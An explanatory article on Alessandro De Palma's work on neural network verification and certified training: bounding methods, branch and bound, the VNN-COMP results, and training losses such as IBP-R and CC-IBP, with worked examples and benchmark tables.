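# Alessandro De Palma on scalable verification and certified training of neural networks

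## Who is Alessandro De Palma, and what does it mean to verify a neural network?

Alessandro De Palma is a machine learning researcher at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE) who works on neural network verification. To verify a network is to take a whole region of possible inputs and either prove that the network behaves correctly on all of them or find one on which it fails. Testing can't provide such a proof, because a network that handles a thousand test images correctly may still fail on a copy of one of them with changes too small to see. De Palma develops verification algorithms, as well as training methods that produce networks for which proofs are easier to find. The LSE's staff profile, *Dr Alessandro De Palma*, places his research "at the intersection of applied optimisation and deep learning". Both tasks involve optimisation because they require finding,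 or at least bounding, the minimum of a function.

He took his doctorate at the University of Oxford under M. Pawan Kumar and Philip Torr. Kumar led the OVAL (Optimization for Vision and Learning) group there and later joined DeepMind, according to Safe and Trusted AI's seminar page *Verification of Neural Networks*. De Palma's thesis, *Efficient neural network verification and training* (2023), presents fast ways to bound what a network can output, the OVAL verifier, and a first training method. A separate part covers networks that learn several tasks at once, for which specialised training schemes did no better than a simple baseline. As a student he interned at DeepMind and held an IBM fellowship, according to the announcement of his later Oxford talk, *Neural network verification*.

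De Palma then took a postdoctoral position at Imperial College London with Alessio Lomuscio, who had co-written one of the early papers on verifying such networks. Most of the work for *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) dates from that time. He next moved to Paris, to the French computer science institute Inria and the École Normale Supérieure. He is now an assistant professor in the LSE's Department of Statistics, though papers and web pages from his Paris years still list him as an Inria researcher. Most of his papers are joint work, but he is the sole author of *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026).

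### Adversarial examples and the robustness property

Much of this research starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but which a network misclassifies. Researchers proposed defences, and stronger attacks then broke several of them, so a network that survives every attack tried so far may still fail against the next one. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) gives this history as a reason to want proofs.

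A proof needs an exact statement of what it proves. An image classifier f takes an image x and computes one score per class; its answer is the class with the highest score. Write c for the correct class and f_c(x) for its score. The perturbation radius ε is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. The network is robust at x if

f_c(x′) > f_i(x′) for every wrong class i and every image x′ within ε of x.

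This is hard because the property must hold for every allowed image. Ordinary image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so at ε = 2/255 each can take up to five values. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 pixel values, so there are up to 5³⁰⁷² images to check, a number with more than two thousand digits. The mathematical property also covers all the fractional values in between.

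Some papers, such as *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Greta Dolcetti and Urban, 2025), use a slightly different definition of robustness. It requires only that the network's answer stays the same as its answer on x, so a network can count as robust even if that answer is wrong. The definition in the training papers requires the correct class.

Verifiers look for the minimum of the margin f_c(x′) − f_i(x′), the lead of the correct class over a wrong one, across the whole region rather than checking images one at a time. If the smallest margin is positive, the property holds. If it is negative, the network misclassifies some image in the region. The same method works for other properties. De Palma and colleagues explain in the 2021 paper that any combination of linear conditions on the outputs can be expressed as extra layers at the end of the network, leaving a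 single output. The sign of that output's minimum shows whether the property holds.

### Why the minimum is hard to find

These networks get their non-linearity from ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If we fix which of the two each ReLU does, the network becomes a linear function, and its minimum is easy to compute. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, and the minimum could be in any of them. Gradient descent does not solve this, because it can stop at a point that is lowest only among nearby points.

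Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of search problems for which every known algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. Their proof builds logic out of ReLUs. Suppose p, q and r are each 0 or 1. Then 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r) equals 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 if none is. A network can combine many such "or" conditions, with a few more ReLUs to rule out values between 0 and 1, so that its minimum output is determined by whether any input satisfies all the conditions. A method that always found the minimum quickly would therefore solve every such logic problem quickly.

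This applies to the worst case. Many individual problems are easy, and most of the skill in verification lies in making more of them easy.

### Bounding a small network

A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show the main methods. Let its output be the margin itself:

y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), with x anywhere from −1 to 1.

At most one of the two ReLUs is active at a time, so together they give the distance of x from zero. The true minimum is 0.5, reached at x = 1 and x = −1, so the property holds. Nobody can see this by inspection in a network with a hundred thousand ReLUs, so a verifier has to establish it by calculation.

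Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the verification method that takes the least computation. It passes a lower and an upper limit through each layer. Here x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1. Since y is 1.5 minus the two outputs, IBP gives it a lower limit of −0.5. This limit is valid, but it doesn't show whether y can fall below zero. It is too low because IBP treats the two ReLUs as unrelated, when both could output 1 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time.

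The triangle relaxation keeps the connection to x. Take a ReLU with input z and output a, and suppose z lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u. The relaxation replaces the bent line of the ReLU with three inequalities:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph, these inequalities enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the bent line. In the example, l is −1 and u is 1, so the third inequality becomes a ≤ (z + 1)/2. ReLU(x) is then at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) at most (1 − x)/2. These two limits add up to 1 whatever x is, so y is at least 0.5. This proves the property, but minimising over all the triangles of a real network means solving a large linear program, which takes far longer than propagating intervals through the layers.

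The answer is exact partly by luck. For 0.6 − ReLU(x) + 2ReLU(x − 0.5) over the same range, the true minimum is 0.1, at x = 0.5. But at that point the triangle allows ReLU(x) to be as high as 0.75 instead of 0.5, so the bound drops to −0.15. Each triangle is the tightest convex region around one ReLU, but the errors of several ReLUs can still add up.

IBP and the triangle relaxation both give incomplete verifiers, which prove the property if the bound is positive but are inconclusive if it is negative.

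Branch and bound turns an incomplete verifier into a complete one by splitting the problem. In the first example, we can split the range at x = 0. On the right half, −x is never positive, so the second ReLU outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 1. Plain IBP, the method that needs the least computation, now gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The left half is the mirror image and gives the same bound. Both bounds are positive, so the property holds on the whole range. The same split also works for the second example, because the triangle relaxation gives the exact minimum of 0.1 once the sign of x is known.

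On a real network, this procedure repeats many times. It computes a lower bound for each open subproblem and discards the subproblem if the bound is positive. It also runs attacks, because any concrete image gives an upper limit on the minimum, and a single image with a negative margin ends the search. It then splits the subproblems that remain open. Cutting the range of every pixel is impractical when there are thousands of them, so verifiers for image networks usually pick a ReLU and split on whether its input is positive or negative. (In the first example the two kinds of cut coincide.) When a subproblem has no unsplit ReLUs left, the network is linear there and a linear program gives the exact minimum. The method therefore always reaches an answer if it runs long enough, but each split can turn one problem into two, so the number of subproblems can grow exponentially.

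### Proved, disproved, undecided

In practice, nobody lets a verifier run that long. De Palma and Urban describe a practical verifier as a function with three possible values: 1 if it proves the property, −1 if it finds a counterexample, and 0 if it runs out of time with subproblems still open. An undecided image may be safe, with a proof that would have taken another hour, or it may have a counterexample that no attack has found. Readers of the literature often treat undecided images as if they belonged to one of the other two cases.

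Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the scoring rules of the annual competition for verification tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and nothing for a timeout. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, which cancels fifteen correct ones. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to prove it, since anybody can check a counterexample by running the network on it. But computers round their arithmetic, so a counterexample very close to the boundary can pass on one machine and fail on another. The organisers put these borderline cases in a separate category, where they earn full points but don't count against a tool that found a proof.

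The explanation research shows what goes wrong when undecided cases aren't labelled separately. It uses a verifier to find which pixels can change without affecting a network's answer, and therefore which ones matter. Under the older definition, a pixel counts as part of the explanation if the verifier either finds a counterexample or times out. De Palma and Urban tried this on networks with about 230,000 ReLUs and a limit of 60 seconds per query. After several hours per image, they had found no counterexamples, so every pixel in those explanations was there because the verifier had timed out.

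Published robustness figures should be read with the same care. Suppose that out of 100 test images, a verifier proves 60 robust, the network misclassifies 25 either outright or under attack, and 15 remain undecided. Certified accuracy, the share proved robust, is 60%, while empirical robustness, the share classified correctly under every attack tried, is 75%. The true figure is between 60% and 75%, and only more computation or better algorithms can narrow that range.

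### Training against the worst case

A verifier can only prove what is true of the network it is given, and only in the time available. In the Oxford talk, De Palma argues that networks of even moderate size can be verified only if their designers have prepared them for it. Training therefore has to take the worst case into account.

Ordinary training adjusts a network to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly it does on each example. Training for robustness would ideally lower the worst-case loss instead, which is the highest loss that any allowed change to the image can cause. De Palma and colleagues point out in the paper on expressive losses that computing this exactly is as hard as verification itself. Training would also have to repeat the computation many times for every image, so both of the older approaches use an approximation.

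Adversarial training approximates the worst-case loss from below. It uses an attack to search within ε for an image with a high loss. A common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss, moving back into the allowed region whenever it leaves. The network then trains on the attack's final image. Because this is only one of the allowed images, its loss cannot exceed the worst case and may be well below it.

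Certified training approximates the worst-case loss from above. An incomplete verifier, usually IBP, computes a lower bound on each margin, and the loss function uses these bounds in place of the true margins. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, increases as a margin shrinks, so the result is at least as high as the worst-case loss.

Both can be calculated for the first example network. With two classes and a margin m, cross-entropy is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The true worst margin is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.47. An attack that stops early, at x = 0.6, finds a margin of 0.9, which gives a loss of 0.34. IBP's margin of −0.5 gives a loss of 0.97, more than double the true value.

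Adversarial training minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss, since the attack it uses may miss the worst image. The resulting networks hold up well against attacks, but verifiers cannot prove much about them in reasonable time. Certified training minimizes an upper bound, which may be far higher than the true worst-case loss. Even a verifier that uses little compute can handle the resulting networks, but De Palma describes their performance on unmodified images as "sub-par". Expressive losses, which he and his colleagues defined in 2023, can take any value between the two bounds.

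## How can a verifier compute tight bounds quickly enough to be useful?

Branch and bound may have to bound a hundred thousand subproblems to reach a result for a single image, so the time each bound takes matters as much as how tight it is. Early verifiers of this kind solved the triangle relaxation with Gurobi, a commercial linear programming solver that runs on CPUs and can work on only a few subproblems at a time. In much of his doctoral work, De Palma looked for algorithms that come close to Gurobi's bounds at a speed nearer to that of interval propagation.

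### Pricing the disagreement between layers

Rudy Bunel, De Palma and colleagues presented one such algorithm in 2020, and De Palma and colleagues extended it in their 2021 paper on branch and bound. The algorithm uses Lagrangian decomposition, an older technique that splits a large optimisation problem into smaller ones and penalises disagreement between their solutions.

The layers of a network depend on each other only because the numbers that leave one layer enter the next. The method makes two copies of those numbers. Copy A is what a linear layer produces, and copy B is what the following ReLUs receive. In the real network A and B are equal. The method lets them differ, but charges a price ρ per unit of difference, so that the quantity to minimise becomes

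output + Σ ρ · (B − A).

The minimisation now splits into one problem per layer and, within each layer, one per ReLU. A linear function over a triangle is lowest at a corner, so for each ReLU the solver only has to compare the function's values at the three corners.

Any values of the Lagrange multipliers give a valid bound. At the point where the relaxed network reaches its minimum, A and B agree, so the multiplier terms vanish and the sum equals that minimum. Minimising the pieces separately searches over this point and many others, so the result can only be the same or lower. The solver can therefore stop at any moment and still have a correct lower bound, called a dual bound.

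The first example from the previous section, y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) with x from −1 to 1, shows how the Lagrange multipliers affect the bound. Let both ReLUs have the same multiplier ρ. The multiplier terms for x and −x then cancel in the input layer, and each ReLU contributes the smallest of −ρ, 0 and ρ − 1, its values at the three corners. At ρ = 0 each contributes −1, and the bound is −0.5, the same as IBP's. At ρ = 0.25 the bound is 0, and at ρ = 0.5 it reaches the true minimum of 0.5. Raising ρ further loosens the bound (ρ = 1 gives −0.5 again), but it stays valid.

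The solver uses the gap between the copies to improve the multipliers ρ. At ρ = 0, the objective is lowest when both ReLUs have an input of 1, but their inputs are x and −x, which cannot both be 1. The gap B − A gives the direction in which the bound rises fastest, so the solver adjusts each multiplier in proportion to it and minimises again. A second version, Proximal, adds a penalty on the squared gap, which lets the solver calculate the best step size directly.

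Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues published a dual method for the same relaxation in 2018. It uses one set of dual variables for the links into linear layers and another for the links into ReLUs, so it has more variables to adjust than the decomposition. De Palma and colleagues, by then with Dvijotham as a co-author, proved that both methods reach the exact triangle bound with optimal dual variables. They also proved that, for any dual variables the older method arrives at, the decomposition gets a bound at least as high by reusing one of the two sets. The second result matters more in practice because nobody runs either method to convergence.

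The Oxford group tested its verifiers on three small image classifiers called Base, Wide and Deep, with 3,172, 6,244 and 6,756 ReLUs. Each network had 100 properties to verify, with a limit of one hour per property. A property combined a photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, with one wrong class and a perturbation radius. Jingyue Lu and Kumar had tuned the radii so that no property would be trivial or hopeless for an older verifier. Properties that timed out count as a full hour in the averages.

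On Wide, Proximal was moderately faster than the method of Dvijotham and colleagues, averaging 499 seconds against 639. Gurobi averaged 1,237 seconds, and most of that larger difference comes from the graphics processor (GPU), which can bound hundreds of subproblems at once. On Base, Gurobi handled about 7,000 subproblems per property in 1,352 seconds, or about 190 milliseconds each, while Proximal handled 166,000 in 809 seconds, or about five milliseconds each. Gurobi needed fewer subproblems because its bounds were tighter, but not few enough to make up for its slowness. Propagation methods were even faster per subproblem, but their bounds were so loose that they timed out on 66% of the Base properties.

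### The convex barrier

Even with optimal dual variables, the bound can be no tighter than the triangle relaxation allows. Hadi Salman and colleagues named this limit the "convex barrier" in 2019. It exists because the relaxation treats each ReLU's input as a single number and ignores that it is a weighted sum of several inputs, each with its own limits.

For example, a network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and one ReLU, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5). If its output is 0.1 − y + 0.5x₂, the true minimum is 0.1. The ReLU's input ranges from −1.5 to 0.5, so the triangle relaxation gives y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/4. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, this allows y to be 0.25, although the real ReLU outputs zero there. The resulting lower bound is −0.15, which is too loose to prove that the output is always positive.

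Ross Anderson and colleagues described a tighter relaxation in 2020, which treats the weighted sum and the ReLU as one unit. It includes a switch s, which is 0 when the ReLU blocks its input and 1 when it passes it on, and which the relaxation allows to take any value in between. Suppose the ReLU has bias b and weights wᵢ that are all positive, and its inputs xᵢ lie between lᵢ and uᵢ. Then for any subset I of the inputs,

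y ≤ Σ(i in I) wᵢ(xᵢ − lᵢ(1 − s)) + s(b + Σ(i not in I) wᵢuᵢ).

For a negative weight, l and u swap. When s is 1, the right-hand side is the ReLU's true input with some of the xᵢ raised to their upper limits, so it is at least y. When s is 0, y is zero and the right-hand side is zero or more. The constraint is therefore valid for any subset.

In the example, the subset containing only x₂ gives y ≤ x₂ − 0.5s. The triangle relaxation, written with the same switch, already includes y ≤ 0.5s. Adding the two inequalities gives 2y ≤ x₂, so y ≤ x₂/2. With this bound, the output is at least 0.1 everywhere, which proves the property.

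Each ReLU in the last hidden layer of Base has 1,024 inputs and so 2¹⁰²⁴ possible constraints, one for each subset of those inputs. No solver can list them all. But a verifier can quickly find the constraint that a given point violates most, because it can consider each input separately. Input i belongs in the subset if xᵢ is below (1 − s)lᵢ + suᵢ. At the point (1, 0) in the example, s and this threshold are both 0.5, so x₂ is in the subset and x₁ is not. This gives the constraint used above.

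Anderson and colleagues solved the relaxation with an off-the-shelf solver, added the most violated constraints and solved it again. This worked on small networks but became too slow on larger ones.

### Active Set and Saddle Point

In *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) combined this relaxation with dual variables, which are weights on its constraints. Their first solver, Active Set, appeared at ICLR in 2021. It starts with the triangle relaxation, assigns a dual variable to each of its constraints, and improves these variables for 500 steps. The dual variables for all the other constraints are zero at this stage, so the solver can leave those constraints out and use no memory for them.

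With the Lagrange multipliers fixed, each variable inside the network takes its upper or lower limit, depending on the sign of its coefficient. Active Set applies the threshold rule at the resulting point to find the most violated constraint for each ReLU. It adds a multiplier for each of these constraints, starting at zero, then resumes adjusting all the multipliers together, resetting any that turn negative to zero. In the bounding tests, the solver repeated the search every 450 steps, adding two constraints per ReLU each time, up to seven per ReLU.

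Choosing the most violated constraint makes sense because the bound rises with a constraint's multiplier at a rate equal to the size of the violation. In the example, suppose we keep the triangle as it is and add only the constraint y ≤ x₂/2, with multiplier p. The bound is then −0.15 + 0.25p until p reaches 1. It becomes positive just above p = 0.6, so a verifier could stop there with a proof, well before finding the best multiplier.

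Active Set uses more memory with every constraint it adds, and a verifier that works on hundreds of subproblems at once soon runs short. The longer version of the paper, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2024, adds a solver called Saddle Point that avoids this problem. The exponentially many dual variables, one per constraint, affect the bound only through a few sums per neuron, so Saddle Point stores just those sums. At each step it moves part of the way towards a new set of dual variables in which at most one per ReLU is above zero, so updating the sums takes only one new term for each ReLU. Memory use therefore grows only in proportion to the size of the network. However, Saddle Point needs an upper limit on the sum of the dual variables for each ReLU. De Palma and his co-authors set this limit by a rule of thumb, and setting it too low loosens the bound.

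To test the bounds alone, De Palma and colleagues used 2,567 CIFAR-10 images and a network with no robustness training, at ε = 5/255. After 600 steps, Active Set produced tighter bounds on average than Gurobi with one extra constraint per neuron, and took about a twentieth of the time. They then ran the solvers inside branch and bound on the Base, Wide and Deep networks. The table gives the average time per property and the share of properties that timed out.

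| Bounding method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle relaxation, authors' own solver | 827 s, 19% | 534 s, 12% | 253 s, 4% |
| Active Set, 100 steps | 422 s, 7% | 170 s, 3% | 227 s, 2% |
| Triangle first, then Active Set, 100 steps | 415 s, 7% | 163 s, 3% | 200 s, 2% |
| Triangle first, then Active Set, 600 steps | 360 s, 6% | 181 s, 3% | 148 s, 1% |
| Triangle first, then Active Set, 1,650 steps | 463 s, 6% | 286 s, 3% | 251 s, 1% |
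| Triangle first, then Saddle Point, 4,000 steps | 435 s, 7% | 403 s, 3% | 483 s, 4% |
| Gurobi, with one extra constraint per ReLU on hard subproblems | 949 s, 15% | 763 s, 6% | 800 s, 2% |
| ERAN | 806 s, 5% | 632 s, 9% | 546 s, 0% |

On Base, Active Set roughly halved the average time and cut timeouts from 19% to 7% compared with the authors' own solver for the looser relaxation. ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich, timed out on 5% of the Base properties and none of the Deep ones. Its times are hard to compare because they come from a different machine, but it settled a few difficult properties that Active Set did not.

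The tightest bounds were not the best choice on any of the three networks. Verification on Base and Deep was faster with 600 steps than with 100 or 1,650, and 100 steps were enough on Wide. Further steps reduced the number of subproblems, but too little to make up for the extra time each bound took.

The "triangle first" rows use a rule that estimates this trade-off for each subproblem. Suppose the current bound is −1 and a split raises it by 0.1 on average. The verifier would then need an estimated ten more levels of splitting, or 2,047 subproblems. If a tighter method would raise the bound by 0.3 straight away, it would need only seven more levels, or 255 subproblems. The tighter method is worth using if each of its bounds takes less than about eight times as long to compute.

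### Choosing which ReLU to split

Choosing good splits can save as much work as tightening the bounds. In the 2021 decomposition paper, De Palma and colleagues introduced Filtered Smart Branching (FSB), a rule for choosing splits. FSB first uses a single backward pass through the network to roughly estimate how much each possible split would raise the bound. It then keeps at most two candidates per layer, computes real bounds for both halves of each, and picks the candidate whose worse half has the highest bound. On Deep, with the bounding method unchanged, FSB cut the average time from 234 seconds to 32. The average was 88 seconds with a neural network that Lu and Kumar had designed to choose the splits, which also had to be trained first.

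The same paper's verifier, BaDNB, also saves time by computing the limits on every ReLU's input only once, at the start. Recomputing them after each split would make the triangles smaller and the bounds tighter. In a test on Base, computing them only once raised the number of subproblems from about 57,000 to 97,000 but cut the average time from 385 seconds to 329.

On the same properties as in the table, the complete BaDNB averaged 309 seconds on Base, 166 on Wide and 10.5 on Deep, using only the triangle relaxation. It was faster than the best Active Set result on Base, about as fast on Wide, and fourteen times faster on Deep. The Active Set experiments had used an older splitting rule, so Active Set could still be combined with BaDNB's newer one. In 2022 De Palma and his co-authors presented UPB, a splitting rule that needs less computation and picks splits of similar quality, alongside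 their training method IBP-R.

### OVAL and its competitors

The OVAL verifier combines these parts, using FSB to choose splits and switching between looser and tighter bounds as needed. The group took part in the verification competition VNN-COMP from its first year, 2020, when the group contributed the Base, Wide and Deep problems. The 2020 competition was a friendly event that did not rank teams on equal terms, because they ran their own tools on different hardware.

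In 2021 the organisers ran all twelve tools themselves. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) report in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* that OVAL and ERAN shared third place, because their order depended on how the scoring treated start-up time and wrong answers. α,β-CROWN won with almost 780 points, VeriNet, from Imperial College London, came second with just over 700, and OVAL had about 582. Five other tools gave at least one answer that was counted as wrong, but OVAL gave none.

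Half of OVAL's gap to the winner came from one set of problems on residual networks, which have connections that skip layers. OVAL could not handle these problems and scored nothing on them. Another third of the gap came from a set in which one of the two networks used sigmoids instead of ReLUs. OVAL came first on the problems its own group had submitted, but only because it was faster, as it and α,β-CROWN each settled 14 of the 30.

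α,β-CROWN comes from a team led by Huan Zhang, and builds on an earlier propagation method called CROWN. CROWN replaces each ReLU with one straight line above it and one below, then carries these lines back through the network to the input. The second example from the previous section, 0.6 − ReLU(x) + 2ReLU(x − 0.5), shows how this works. For ReLU(x) the method uses the upper line (x + 1)/2. For the other ReLU it needs a lower line, and any line α(x − 0.5) with a slope α between 0 and 1 is valid. CROWN's fixed rule sets α to 0 here, which gives a bound of −0.4. With α = 0.25 the terms in x cancel and the bound is −0.15, the same as the triangle relaxation's.

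α,β-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent on a GPU. The β in its name stands for prices on the conditions that splits impose, for example that a certain ReLU's input is positive. This makes it a close relative of De Palma's methods. De Palma and colleagues had shown that the bound from a method like CROWN is also what the decomposition gives at one particular set of prices, and they used those prices as a starting point. OVAL's 2021 entry in turn borrowed β-CROWN for its faster bounds and kept Active Set for the harder subproblems.

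α,β-CROWN won again in 2022, according to VNN-COMP (2022), and its developers have since added cutting planes. These are extra constraints that shrink a relaxation without excluding anything the network can really do, and the constraints of Anderson and colleagues are one kind. The field has thus kept the idea behind Active Set, but applies it on top of fast propagation.

Ladner and colleagues list thirteen tools for 2026, with α,β-CROWN first, Vibecheck second and PyRAT third. OVAL is no longer among them. Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, and it also combines bound propagation and tuned slopes with branch and bound on a GPU. Even α,β-CROWN times out on some networks trained to be easy to verify. A deliberately simple entry, which runs one attack and then CROWN with and without tuned slopes, without any splitting, came ninth.

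## How can a network be trained so that its robustness can be proved?

A network trained on IBP bounds loses much of its standard accuracy. A network that will be verified with branch and bound, a much stronger verifier than IBP, should not have to lose as much. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022) based their training method, IBP-R, on this idea in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*. IBP-R makes two changes to adversarial training so that the network is easier to verify.

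### IBP-R

The first change is to train on attacks from a larger region than the one to be verified. IBP-R trains a network on attacks of up to 4.2/255 when the goal is to prove robustness at 2/255. A network that withstands the larger attacks usually has wide margins at 2/255, so a verifier can prove robustness even with fairly loose bounds.

The other change is a penalty on the triangle relaxation. For a ReLU whose input lies between l and u, the penalty is

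½ · max(−l, 0) · max(u, 0),

which is the area of the triangle. It is zero if the input cannot change sign, because the ReLU is then linear and the relaxation is exact. An input range from −1 to 1 gives an area of 0.5, while a range from −0.1 to 1.9, which is just as wide, gives 0.095. Training therefore narrows the ranges or moves them to one side of zero. IBP supplies l and u, so the penalty needs little computation. In one variant, the penalty is dropped for any image on which the attack succeeds, since there is nothing to prove about that image.

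The best earlier method of this kind was COLT, which Mislav Balunović and Martin Vechev published in 2020. COLT trains a network in stages. Each stage freezes the early layers, computes a relaxation of everything they can output, and trains the remaining layers against attacks inside that relaxation. Every stage has its own perturbation radius and penalty weight, which makes COLT hard to set up. IBP-R trains all layers together with a single penalty weight.

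On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP-R reached 78.19% standard accuracy and 61.97% certified accuracy, averaged over three runs. De Palma and colleagues also ran their own implementation of COLT, which reached 78.37% and 61.88%. The accuracies are nearly the same, but IBP-R took 2.6 hours to train and COLT took 8.5.

IBP-R did much worse at 8/255, with 51.43% standard and 27.87% certified accuracy. Zhouxing Shi and colleagues had reached 48.28% standard and 34.42% certified accuracy with plain IBP training. Their network had eight times as many parameters, so the comparison is not quite fair to IBP-R, but COLT had the same weakness at this radius.

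### Expressive losses

By 2023 several groups had found ways to mix attacks with IBP bounds, each with its own formula. De Palma and colleagues proposed that the successful mixtures have one property in common, which they called expressivity. A training loss with a coefficient α (unrelated to the slope α in CROWN) is expressive if it meets three conditions:

- For every α from 0 to 1, it lies between the adversarial loss and the IBP loss.
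- It changes continuously with α and increases as α increases.
- It equals the adversarial loss at α = 0 and the IBP loss at α = 1.

To show how simple such a loss can be, they defined three. Write m for the margin that an attack finds and b for IBP's lower bound on the margin. Then

CC-IBP = loss((1 − α)·m + α·b),

MTL-IBP = (1 − α)·loss(m) + α·loss(b),

Exp-IBP = loss(m)^(1 − α) · loss(b)^α.

CC-IBP (CC stands for "convex combination") averages the margins before computing the loss. With more than two classes, it averages the margins for each wrong class separately. MTL-IBP averages the two losses, as in multi-task learning, and Exp-IBP averages their logarithms.

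Suppose there are two classes, the attack finds a margin of 1, and IBP's lower bound on the margin is −3. With cross-entropy, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), the adversarial loss is 0.313 and the IBP loss is 3.049. At α = 0.1, CC-IBP uses the weighted average margin of 0.6, which gives a loss of 0.437. Exp-IBP gives 0.393 and MTL-IBP gives 0.587. More than half of the MTL-IBP loss comes from IBP, although IBP has a tenth of the weight. With cross-entropy, the MTL-IBP loss is never lower than the other two at the same α, so MTL-IBP usually needs a smaller α to produce a similar network.

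SABR, which Mark Niklas Müller and colleagues published in 2023, looks quite different but is also expressive. It runs an attack, draws a small box around the image it finds, and applies IBP only to that box. Here α is the size of the box relative to the whole region. In the example from the first section, y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) with x from −1 to 1, the attack stopped at x = 0.6, so SABR gives a margin of 0.9 at α = 0. At α = 0.25 the box runs from 0.35 to 0.85, and IBP gives a bound of 0.65. At α = 0.5 SABR shifts the box to fit inside the region, so it runs from 0 to 1 and the bound is 0.5, the true minimum. At α = 1 the box is the whole region and the bound is −0.5.

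The general proof follows the same steps. The box for a larger α contains the box for any smaller α, so the bound can only fall and the loss can only rise as α grows. IBP's bounds also change continuously with the edges of the box.

Between the two ends, an expressive loss can be higher or lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. A verifier still has to check the network after training.

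### Choosing α

A low α gives the trained network the drawbacks of adversarial training, and a high α gives it those of IBP training. In tests on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, De Palma and colleagues found that standard accuracy fell steadily as α rose, while certified accuracy could rise at first and then fall.

The best value of α depends heavily on the perturbation radius. At 8/255 they used 0.5 for all three losses. At 2/255 they used 0.01 for CC-IBP, 0.004 for MTL-IBP and 0.095 for Exp-IBP. Small changes in α sharply changed the results of Exp-IBP.

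These values reflect how much certified accuracy the verifier can add after training. For the CC-IBP network trained for 2/255, IBP proves none of the test images robust. Adding CROWN brings certified accuracy to 52.37%, and branch and bound raises it to 63.78%. At 8/255, IBP alone certifies 34.02%, and branch and bound raises this only to 35.27%. Because branch and bound helps much less at the larger radius, training has to produce a network for which IBP alone certifies nearly all the images that branch and bound can.

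### Results as of 2024

De Palma and colleagues trained the same seven-layer network in all their experiments and verified it with a version of OVAL, allowing up to 30 minutes per image. Besides CIFAR-10, they used TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and ImageNet64, the ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes. The table gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent.

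| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | ImageNet64, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 80.09 / 63.78 | 53.71 / 35.27 | 38.61 / 26.39 | 19.62 / 11.87 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 53.35 / 35.44 | 37.56 / 26.09 | 20.15 / 12.13 |
| Exp-IBP | 80.61 / 61.65 | 53.97 / 35.04 | 38.71 / 26.18 | 22.73 / 13.30 |
| STAPS | 79.76 / 62.98 | 52.82 / 34.65 | 28.98 / 22.16 | – |
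| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 | 14.79 / 9.54 |

STAPS combines SABR's small boxes with a second attack inside the network. IBP bounds the outputs of the early layers, and the attack searches within those bounds for the worst input to the later layers. SortNet uses an architecture that limits how much a small change to the input can affect the output.

The largest gains were on TinyImageNet, where CC-IBP beat STAPS by almost ten points in standard accuracy and four in certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 the improvement in certified accuracy was less than one point. SortNet had five points more certified accuracy than any of the expressive losses at 8/255, but it was well behind them on the other three benchmarks.

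Exp-IBP's lead on ImageNet64 may not mean much. To save computation, De Palma and colleagues ran branch and bound on that dataset only for networks trained with α of at least 0.05. This restriction favoured Exp-IBP, and they suspect that lower values of α would give better results.

### Does a closer approximation train a better network?

Earlier work, including the papers on SABR and STAPS, assumed that a training loss closer to the true worst-case loss would produce a better network. De Palma and colleagues tested this with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR. They set aside a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, trained on the rest, and tried five values of α for each loss and radius.

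They estimated the worst-case loss on 100 of the held-out images with branch and bound, running the verifier for 15 seconds on each margin. They let it continue even after it had proved a margin positive, to tighten the bound. The resulting loss is still an upper bound on the true worst case, but a much closer one than IBP's.

They then compared two ways to choose α: taking the network with the lowest sum of standard loss and branch-and-bound loss, or the one whose training loss was closest to the branch-and-bound loss. At 2/255, these led to different values of α for all three methods. After retraining CC-IBP on the full training set, the lowest-sum choice, α = 0.01, gave 79.95% standard and 63.70% certified accuracy on the test images. The closest approximation, α = 0.003, gave 81.93% and 61.12%. For SABR, choosing the closest approximation instead of the lowest sum lowered certified accuracy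 by more than three points.

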